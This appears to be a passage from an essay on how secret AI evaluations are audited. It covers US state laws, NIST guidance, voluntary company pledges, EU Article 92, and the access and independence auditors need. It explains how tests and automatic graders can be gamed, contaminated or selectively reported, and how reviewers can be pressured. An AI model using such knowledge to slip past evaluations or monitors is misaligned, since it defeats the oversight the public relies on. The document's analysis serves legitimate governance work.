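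In the United States, the binding rules come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. This makes a company's own published practices legally binding, but only for catastrophic risks, so the law doesn't cover OpenAI's promise about personality and flattery. When developers release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks, but they don't have to use any.

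Illinois SB 315 goes further and provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Such an audit can establish whether a company followed its written procedures, but it can uncover a faulty test only if the auditor is allowed to read the test.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. A register helps to exclude dishonest auditors, but it doesn't show whether an auditor saw enough of a system to judge it.

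Federal guidance is voluntary. NIST advises evaluators that tasks and scoring must measure what they are meant to measure and be hard to game, or the results may not hold outside the test. Its broader AI Risk Management Framework recommends regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not build the system. Using internal experts is the weaker option, but it would at least separate the people who train a model from the people who judge it.

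The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged that month to embed outside evaluators. Such pledges can be useful, and companies can adopt them much faster than a legislature can pass a law, but companies can also withdraw them, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

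### Who checks a secret measure

When a test is secret, an auditor has to check it on the public's behalf and needs more than a summary of the results to do so. The access the auditor needs depends on what could have gone wrong.

| What the auditor wants to establish | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The test measures what the developer claims | The items, answers and scoring code, with a random sample of scored transcripts |
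| The test stayed out of training | A search of the training data, and a record of which graders supplied rewards |
| The published score is not the luckiest of many | A log of every version tested |
| The developer did not lower its standard | Thresholds with dates earlier than the results |
| The automatic grader does not miss too much | A random sample of outputs it did not flag, for people to read |

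The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, for example in write-once storage. OpenAI proposed this for investigating incidents, but an auditor could use the same records to check that a developer had not removed an awkward result. A log of the versions tested is just as important and easier to keep, because each test needs only one line.

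Outside evaluators can find things that a developer's own tests miss, even without full access. According to thezvi, OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, whereas the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. If OpenAI had reported only its own tests, readers wouldn't have known that the results conflicted, though the conflict doesn't show which result is right.

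Independence is a separate problem from access. A developer that chooses its auditor, pays the fee and controls publication can influence the outcome without asking anyone to lie. Suppose five firms are each competent enough to catch a serious fault 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. One firm would wrongly clear the model 20% of the time. If the developer can hire all five and publish only the best report, the chance that at least one clears it is

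1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The figure would return to 20% if the developer had to name its auditor before the work began and publish whatever the auditor found.

Reviewers can also face subtler pressure. In its review, Redwood Research says it wants to do more of this work and invites other AI companies to get in touch. It thanks OpenAI staff for discussions that substantially informed the commentary. Neither is improper, and disclosing them helps readers judge the review, but a reviewer who depends on companies' invitations has a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR had a similar difficulty when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

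Ideally, someone other than the developer would appoint the auditor. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts who are independent of the developers, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can use this power when a developer's documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The article does not provide for routine inspections before every release.

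Developers have serious objections to wider access because a hidden test loses its usefulness if the items leak, and every extra reader increases the risk of a leak. Auditors can reduce this risk by reading the items on the developer's premises.

Users' conversations pose a different problem, because people did not write them for an auditor to read. Removing names and other identifying details helps but can distort the evidence. OpenAI suspected this had happened when its graders reported an increase in fabricated facts. An auditor could often start with simulated replies or conversations that users have agreed to share, and ask for private conversations only when a finding depends on them.

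The security objection is strongest for models that can attack computer systems. To test such a model properly, an evaluator may need a version without its usual safeguards, which would be dangerous if someone stole or misused it. Sending the model's weights to several small auditing firms would be reckless. Evaluators can instead work on the developer's own secured systems, or a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute can do the most sensitive work. The institute and Apollo Research both contributed alignment evaluations to the GPT-6 Astra card, so outside testing of advanced models is feasible.

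An evaluator on the developer's premises still depends on the developer for accounts, data and explanations. If staff choose which transcripts to show, the evaluator may see a careful selection without knowing it. Evaluators therefore need to draw their own sample from a complete log. They also need to be free to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, after removing details that would help an attacker.
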